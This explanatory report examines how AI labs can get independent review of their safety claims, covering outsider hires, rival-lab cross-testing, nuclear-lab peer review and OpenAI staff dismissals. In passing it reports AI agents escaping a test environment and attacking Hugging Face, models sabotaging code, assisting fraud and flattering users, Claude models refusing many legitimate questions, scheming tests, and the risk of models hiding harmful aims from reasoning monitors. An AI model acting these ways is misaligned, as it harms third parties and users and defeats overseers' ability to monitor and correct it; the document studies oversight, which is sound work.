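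Shadowing can also pass on the old reviewer's assumptions. At a lab, the successor could write an independent assessment before comparing notes with the predecessor. Keeping the old reviewer alongside the new one might preserve more knowledge, but Short and colleagues found that teams reported fewer violations when even one member had audited the site before.

### A new company or a new pool

Someone hired from another lab may still come from the same hiring pool. In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness to reduce harms from its technology in areas such as cybersecurity and users' mental health, according to Fortune (2025). In February 2026, it gave the job to Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on AI safety at Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. Sam Altman called Scandinaro "by far the best candidate".

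The job is broader than internal review, but it shows why labs tend to hire from the same pool. Altman had warned that the new head would "jump into the deep end pretty much immediately", which favors someone who already knows the subject. A recruit from Anthropic may know tests that OpenAI doesn't use, and has no past decisions at OpenAI to defend. But safety researchers at the leading labs have probably studied much the same dangers. The equity also gives the recruit a financial stake in OpenAI from the start.

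Someone from a new pool, such as an aviation accident investigator, would have learned outside AI what needs checking. The nuclear industry is another possible source. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, left the company and argued in The Atlantic that AI labs should run like nuclear plants. A lab that took this advice would need people who know how nuclear plants catch mistakes, and some of them could review its safety claims. Biosecurity specialists may be closer to the existing pool, because organizations such as SecureBio already work with the labs.

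A specialist hired as an employee could also see evidence that the company withholds from most outsiders, so redactions wouldn't cancel out the benefit of their different blind spots.

An unusual job history doesn't guarantee that someone will find different faults. A lab could check by giving candidates an old safety argument with known faults. Suppose the argument has 20 faults and the current reviewers found 15. One candidate finds 14 of those 15 and one of the five the reviewers missed. Another finds seven of the 15 and four of the five. An ordinary test would count total faults and rank the first candidate higher, 15 to 11, but the second would add more to the team.

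Short and colleagues' data also show that a team's membership can affect how many violations it reports. Mixed teams of men and women reported 7% more violations than all-male teams, and all-female teams reported 6% more. Both differences are larger than the 4% difference associated with a returning auditor. The difference between mixed and all-female teams could easily be due to chance, so the data don't show that the mixing itself helped.

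### Getting colleagues to listen

A newcomer from outside can improve a group's decision without contributing a new idea. In a 2009 experiment by Katherine Phillips, Katie Liljenquist and Margaret Neale, a newcomer joined each group about five minutes after it started working on a problem. Groups were more likely to solve the problem if the newcomer was a social outsider, according to the Kellogg School of Management (2009). The researchers concluded that the outsider's presence made the existing members behave differently. The outsiders didn't necessarily ask harder questions or know anything the others didn't.

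The groups with outsiders also felt less confident and thought their discussions had gone worse. A manager who judged a review team by how smoothly its meetings went might conclude that hiring an outsider was a mistake. The experiment gave every group a newcomer, so it doesn't show that adding one is better than leaving a group alone.

When a newcomer does know something important, the group may not use it. In 2026, Sydney Phlegar and three colleagues published an experiment in which 370 three-person teams each chose one of four applicants for a pilot's job. According to Silicon Canals, two members chatted for five minutes before the third joined them online. The information they all had made the best applicant look like the worst, but one member also had extra facts that showed otherwise. Teams chose the right applicant 28.7% of the time when an original member had those facts, and only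 15% of the time when the newcomer did. In a pilot test, individuals given all the information chose correctly 75% of the time.

Telling teams that a member had scored well on a test of judgment didn't clearly help them choose correctly. They did so 23.5% of the time when the member with the key facts was said to have scored well and 16.0% of the time when that member was said to have scored badly, a difference too uncertain to rely on. So an impressive title may not be enough to get a new reviewer heard. But the teams were strangers who typed to each other for ten minutes, and the researchers hadn't registered their predictions in advance, so the result needs repeating.

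Aimée Kane, Linda Argote and John Levine reported in 2005 that groups more readily adopted a newcomer's better method when they saw the newcomer as part of a larger group they all belonged to. Kane argues on a page about the research, *Knowledge transfer*, that this shared identity makes people consider a newcomer's method more carefully, whereas the older view was that it makes them accept each other's opinions blindly. In a later experiment, *Unlocking Knowledge Transfer Potential* (Kane, 2010), shared identity made the most difference when the method's advantages were hard to see.

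In an AI lab, the people most likely to notice something new may be the least likely to persuade their colleagues. Becoming one of "us" could make them more persuasive but less critical.

The outsider can still be the better choice. In the 100-fault example, an outsider has a 90% chance of finding a fault that the lab's staff find hard to spot, compared with 10% for a like-minded reviewer. Even if colleagues acted on the outsider's objections only half as often as on the like-minded reviewer's, the outsider would get four and a half times as many of those faults fixed. But Kane's later experiment suggests that colleagues may be especially reluctant to accept a point that is hard to demonstrate, as many objections about hidden aims or untested assumptions are.

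Other research suggests that outsiders can be more persuasive than insiders. *The effects of categorically based expectations on minority influence* found that people responded best when those who seemed different also held different opinions, and that a dissenter from outside the group could have more influence than one from inside. Colleagues might accept a challenge from a nuclear engineer because they expect one, but resent it from someone they thought agreed with them. Hayashi (2023), in *Newcomers and the Innovative Group Process*, also found that a different perspective influenced the majority more when it came from a newcomer than from a founding member, though the 231 students in those experiments were working with chatbots. Together, the studies don't settle whether an outside hire at a lab would have more influence or less.

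Colleagues may also underrate a newcomer's work. *How Do Socially Distinctive Newcomers Fare?* describes a field experiment in schools in which existing staff rated new employees without the usual educational background as less competent, although they performed just as well as the other new employees. Both kinds of newcomer prompted the staff to reflect more on their work. If a lab bases a reviewer's pay and promotion on colleagues' opinions, it may drive away people it hired for being different.

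An outside hire can also make up for a lack of influence by testing an objection. For example, a former accident investigator might suspect that one careless update could disable the lab's monitoring, and ask an engineer to try such an update on a test system.

### How long a newcomer stays different

A hire from another field may start to adopt the local view almost immediately. Phlegar and colleagues think five minutes of conversation was enough to turn two strangers into insiders, though they didn't test any teams without that conversation. Newcomers who resemble the existing group often quietly adopt its opinion, and a lab continues to socialize its hires for years.

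Suppose a hire starts with a 10% estimate that a model has a certain hidden fault, colleagues put it at 1%, and the hire closes half the remaining gap each year. The hire's estimate falls to 5.5% after one year and 3.25% after two. If a clue is ten times more likely when the fault is present, a reviewer investigates only if their starting estimate is above about 3.2%, so the hire would stop investigating such clues soon after two years. If attachment to the company made the hire treat the clue as only four times as likely, the threshold would rise to 7.7%, and the hire's estimate would fall below it after about five months. These figures are invented, and none of the studies above measured how quickly a specialist's beliefs change in a new job.

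A lab could hire specialist reviewers for fixed terms of perhaps two years, but it would lose them just as they came to understand its systems. They would also have a reason to please the lab if their contracts could be renewed, and might start looking for another job there if not. A university or an aviation regulator could instead lend the lab an employee, who would have a job to return to and might still think of themselves as an academic or an inspector. The lab would have to pay a salary without equity, and both employers would have to agree on what the reviewer could say afterwards.

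Like evaluators who work inside a lab, a new hire could write down their doubts before meeting the team, then after a year give a reason for each doubt that had faded. The reasons could show whether the hire is learning or just fitting in. "We ran the test and it worked" is a good reason to be less worried, while "Nobody here thinks this is likely" is a sign that the hire has adopted the lab's prior. Many of the first doubts will be naive, and someone will have to spend time answering them.

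Hiring several people from the same field might also slow the change, because they could remind each other what people in that field would question. Each team in Phlegar's experiment had only one newcomer, so the results don't show how much of the newcomer's disadvantage came from being new and how much from being alone.

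## Ties to researchers at rival labs

A specialist hired from another field gradually becomes like any other employee, but a researcher at a rival lab works for a different company and already knows how frontier models behave. If Anthropic asked people at OpenAI or Google DeepMind to attack one of its safety claims, they would have no manager at Anthropic and probably no attachment to it. Any commercial gain for them would come from finding a fault.

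Researchers from rival labs would still have a lot in common with the people they were reviewing. The labs hire from each other and from the same training programs, so a rival's researcher has probably learned to look for the same dangers. Most people at a leading lab also presumably think building frontier AI is acceptable, or at least that it is better to take part. A rival's researcher may well resemble the outsider in the earlier example who read an odd test result correctly but didn't investigate because they shared the team's prior.

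How much a reviewer from a rival lab adds depends on how far the two labs' blind spots overlap. In the 100-fault example, 9 faults get past both reviewers if they are like-minded, and 2.6 if they find entirely different faults hard to spot. If seven of the ten faults that are hard for the rival are also hard for the lab's own reviewer, 7.1 get past both, which is only slightly better than adding another colleague.

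### Two labs test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's publicly released models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, mostly with step-by-step reasoning switched on. Anthropic tested the models that then powered ChatGPT. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests and published their results at the same time. Neither found a seriously misaligned model, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025).

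| What the test measured | Tested by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a password secret | OpenAI | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 all scored perfectly |
| Obeying the developer when a user asks for something else | OpenAI | The Claude models slightly outperformed o3 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | OpenAI | The Claude models did less well than o3 and o4-mini |
| Avoiding false statements | OpenAI | The Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time; o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more things up |
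| Scheming | OpenAI | o3 and Sonnet 4 did best; Opus 4 and o4-mini were weaker |
| Refusing to help with misuse | Anthropic | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated more often than the Claude models |

Both companies published results that favored the competitor. Anthropic found o3 better aligned than its own Opus 4 in most of the respects it tested, according to a summary of its report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. It also found that the Claude models regularly flattered users and sometimes confirmed their delusions, according to Briefly's digest of the Techzine article. Anthropic learned from OpenAI's tests that its models' caution made them less useful, because they refused so many questions, and that they were still often wrong when they answered.

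OpenAI learned less. It wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic had found generally matched its own research priorities, and that its internal tests had already shown the strength of its reasoning models. We would expect this if the two labs share priors, but also if both had correctly identified the main problems. Some of Anthropic's scenarios did cover topics that OpenAI had not prioritized, including whistleblowing, bizarre behavior, and conversations about spirituality and gratitude.

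A lab's tests also reflect the faults it has already seen in its own models. To test how Claude handled conflicting instructions, OpenAI reused prompts that its staff had found to defeat particular models. OpenAI expected Claude to do well because the prompts targeted OpenAI's models. Another lab's tests can reveal a fault that a model's developer never thought to look for, but they are less likely to reveal one that only that developer's models have.

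The exercise covered much less than an internal reviewer's job does. OpenAI looked for worrying tendencies but did not try to estimate how likely they were to cause real-world harm. Testing a released model would not have uncovered the flaws in Anthropic's employee survey or shown that filters were not running on its contractors' platforms.

Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists no second joint exercise through July 2026, though Anthropic has continued to test competitors' models on its own. In October 2025 it reported on more than 300,000 questions put to models from four developers, and it released Petri, an auditing tool that anyone, including rivals, can use. In July 2026 it published case studies of models from several developers sabotaging code and assisting fraud. A lab can run such tests without a partner if it has access to the models. Briefly's digest reports that Anthropic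 withdrew OpenAI's access soon after the 2025 tests in a dispute over terms of use, though the dispute may have been unrelated to the tests.

### Joint papers and a standards body

Researchers at rival labs also write papers together. In 2025, people from several labs and outside organizations published the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. It argued that monitoring models' written reasoning gives developers a chance to notice bad intentions, but that changes in how they build models could take that chance away. Korbak and the two other researchers OpenAI later dismissed started the paper before they joined the company, and two of the three were lead authors.

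A position paper can include only claims that all its authors accept, so it is a poor place for one lab to criticize another. But it can give critics a standard to apply later. Turner, Scorah and Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, pointed out that OpenAI's chief scientist had co-authored the position paper and that the company then released GPT-6 Astra, which it describes in its own documentation as harder to monitor. The comparison is persuasive because OpenAI can't easily dismiss a standard its chief scientist helped write.

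Agreement between labs can also spread a blind spot. If several companies rely on reading their models' reasoning, they could all miss a model that learns to pursue harmful aims without writing them down. The paper at least called the method fragile, which gives each lab a reason to check whether it still works.

In September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body that would test advanced models before release, according to CNN, as cited in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The talks followed a July essay in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led organization modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Elon Musk went further that month and called for the leading American companies and three or four Chinese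 ones to test each other's models before release.

These plans would have different effects on shared priors. If each company used its own tests on the others' models, every model would be tested under several sets of assumptions. A standards body would probably give every model the same tests, which is cheaper and makes the results easier to compare, but every company could then miss a fault that those tests don't detect. OpenAI wanted more standardization after the 2025 exercise, to make future rounds easier.

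A standards body would also need some power over its members. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy organization, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change companies' behavior without other measures, such as a requirement that companies fix the problems testers find.

### How Los Alamos and Livermore check each other

Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, which design the explosive part of US nuclear weapons, have reviewed each other's work for decades under much stricter secrecy than AI labs. Until 1992, they could test a weapon by exploding it. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) describes such a test as in some sense the ultimate peer review. When the tests stopped, the laboratories had to rely much more on calculations and expert criticism.

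Each laboratory takes part in about 800 reviews a year, and about half of them involve only its own staff. The arrangement most relevant to AI dates from 2008 and lets each director ask a team at the other laboratory to assess the weapons the director is responsible for. The team does its own calculations with its own computer models and reports directly to that director. The director considers its findings and the home team's response when writing an annual assessment of the weapons.

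The laboratories deliberately use different methods. For example, they have used fundamentally different approaches to calculate how plutonium behaves under extreme conditions. If two teams with different assumptions get similar results, both laboratories trust the results more. If the results differ, the teams look for the reason. The National Academies committee found that this had settled some long-standing disagreements about plutonium.

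The committee concluded that the reviews were mostly "healthy and robust", but it warned that a group of only insiders may be too close to a program to notice subtle weaknesses. Sandia's in-house reviews had missed a mathematical error in a safety system. A reviewer from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, who had not worked on weapons systems, found it. In another case, Los Alamos and Livermore disagreed about how plutonium ages, and both eventually adopted a method suggested by someone who knew about nuclear fuel but had no experience with weapons.

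The committee described three main examples of the value of outside review. In two of them, the crucial help came from someone with a different background, not from the rival designers. Three examples chosen by the laboratories prove little, but they fit the idea that a reviewer's training matters more than their employer.

The committee found few cases of a review leading to a major change of course. It thought this was partly because the design teams usually get things right. It also suggested that the greatest benefit may come before the review, when designers who know experts will question them recheck their work and find their own mistakes. An AI lab could gain from a rival's review in the same way, even if the rival found nothing.

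The committee looked for problems that peer review had missed and found no clear examples. But without nuclear tests, a fault that every reviewer missed could stay hidden for a long time.

Independence is also hard to maintain. Staff were moving between the laboratories, and officials were encouraging them to share computer codes, so some observers worried that the laboratories were becoming too alike. The committee advised the directors to watch who sat on review panels. In the 1990s, two separate teams reassessed the same warhead over several years, but smaller reviews that seemed less cumbersome soon replaced this more thorough approach.

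One review went badly because the two laboratories were competing to design a new warhead. Each team criticized the other's design at a large meeting attended by government officials. Both designs improved, but the meeting caused resentment that persisted when the committee wrote its report. The committee thought the teams should have been able to criticize each other's designs and respond before presenting them to officials. No funding depends on the annual reviews, and some current and former directors attributed the reviews' success to having "no winner and no loser".

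AI companies would find these conditions difficult to copy. Los Alamos and Livermore both work for the US government, their reviewers can see each other's secrets, and Congress authorized and funded the annual reviews. AI companies keep many of their secrets from each other, and a bad review could send customers to the reviewer's employer. Reviews between AI labs would also share a limitation with the weapons reviews. Reviewers at the weapons laboratories don't ask whether the country should have nuclear weapons, and reviewers from a rival AI lab are equally unlikely to ask whether anyone should be building frontier models.

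### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Ties between labs depend on employees feeling free to talk to outsiders. On October 1, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three people, whom the press identified as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation into how its AI agents escaped a test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let two safety research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records of the attack, and Korbak was METR's technical contact.

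OpenAI said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The violations included work involving an outside evaluator, according to The Straits Times (*OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*, 2026). The company later told NPR that the three had broken its rules more than once and that the problem went beyond the work involving the evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). A research leader wrote in an internal memo that OpenAI does not fire people for raising concerns.

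The three give a different account. Korbak said that OpenAI gave him only a spoken explanation, citing the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Balesni said the company told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organizations, and denied sharing its intellectual property. Wang's case involved access to an executive's email account. She said she had received the access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and had accidentally opened a sensitive message, which she reported within minutes.

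Balesni's work came closest to a tie between rival labs. He was trying to get several companies to commit to keeping their models' reasoning monitorable, which required a lot of contact with outsiders. According to the letter from Korbak and colleagues, he coordinated with board members and top executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not said publicly which actions broke its rules. The evidence about the effect on colleagues is also limited. The three said that current employees were afraid to speak and no longer knew which outside contacts the company allowed, but they had already left when they wrote this. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

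One of their fears was that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR. That had not happened by November, when the company invited METR and other organizations to work with its internal systems. But an official program doesn't replace informal conversations in which a researcher asks someone at another lab whether an argument sounds wrong. Even if OpenAI was right about all three dismissals, employees who don't know exactly what their colleagues did wrong may avoid conversations that the rules permit. Korbak and colleagues asked the company to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organizations, which would help whichever account of the dismissals is true.

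### Trade secrets and antitrust law

Companies also have ordinary commercial reasons to limit these conversations. Anthropic redacted evidence from METR's October assessment on the grounds that it could help other developers, and showing such evidence to a reviewer from a rival lab would carry the same risk. The 2025 tests largely avoided this problem because the models were already public, but a rival could hardly judge a full risk report without learning how the company trains and uses its models.

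Redactions would also do more damage to a rival's review than to one by someone from a different field. In the earlier example, a reviewer with entirely different hard faults had to see about 58% of the document's faults to be a better addition than a like-minded colleague. A rival who shares seven of the lab's ten hard faults would have to see 82%.

A rival can help a lab in some ways without either sharing secrets. It could send a list of assumptions it would want to check, much as METR did in 2025, and the lab's internal reviewers could work through it. It could also suggest kinds of fault to plant in a test of those reviewers, including some that their own colleagues might not have thought of.

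Antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, is another obstacle. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow talks about safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

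The legal risk probably depends on what the labs do together. If one lab tests another's model and publishes the faults, customers learn more and both labs can still release what they like. If labs jointly commit not to build models that are hard to monitor, they limit what they can sell, so they are more likely to be sued, even if everyone involved cares only about safety. Finding each other's blind spots mostly requires the first, less risky kind of cooperation. But researchers may not know what the law allows, and a lawsuit based on public statements could make them cautious about private conversations too.

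### What rivals might leave out or exaggerate

Rivals may hold back criticism of practices they share. A company that relies on reading its models' reasoning has little to gain by telling the public that this method is unreliable, because the criticism would apply to its own models. This silence has the same effect as redaction. A rival that kept quiet about half the faults in a document because its own safety argument shared them would add less than a like-minded colleague, even if the rival and the lab found entirely different faults hard to spot.

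The opposite danger is that rivals will exaggerate faults to win customers or settle scores. Ough (2026), in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?*, notes that Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, calls OpenAI's chief executive "Scam Altman". Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it was commercializing AI too fast.

But someone who wants to embarrass a competitor also has a good reason to look hard for faults. A refutation is just as useful if the critic's motive was selfish. If a rival hands over its tests and the model's responses, the lab can check the claim itself. Motives matter more when the criticism is a judgment that nobody can test, such as the claim that a company doesn't take warnings seriously.

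The 2025 exercise gives little sign of exaggeration, since both companies reported some results in which the other's models did better. But both knew they were about to publish findings about each other's models, which may have discouraged harsh but fair criticism as well as unfair attacks.

A lab that wants frank criticism could ask for it from a rival that uses different safety methods. A company that relies mainly on interpretability has less reason to protect the reputation of chain-of-thought monitoring, and its researchers have probably spent more time thinking about what a model's written reasoning leaves out. The company that relies on monitoring could review the interpretability work in return. Each would be testing an assumption that its own safety argument doesn't depend on, much as Los Alamos and Livermore check each other's calculations with different models of plutonium.
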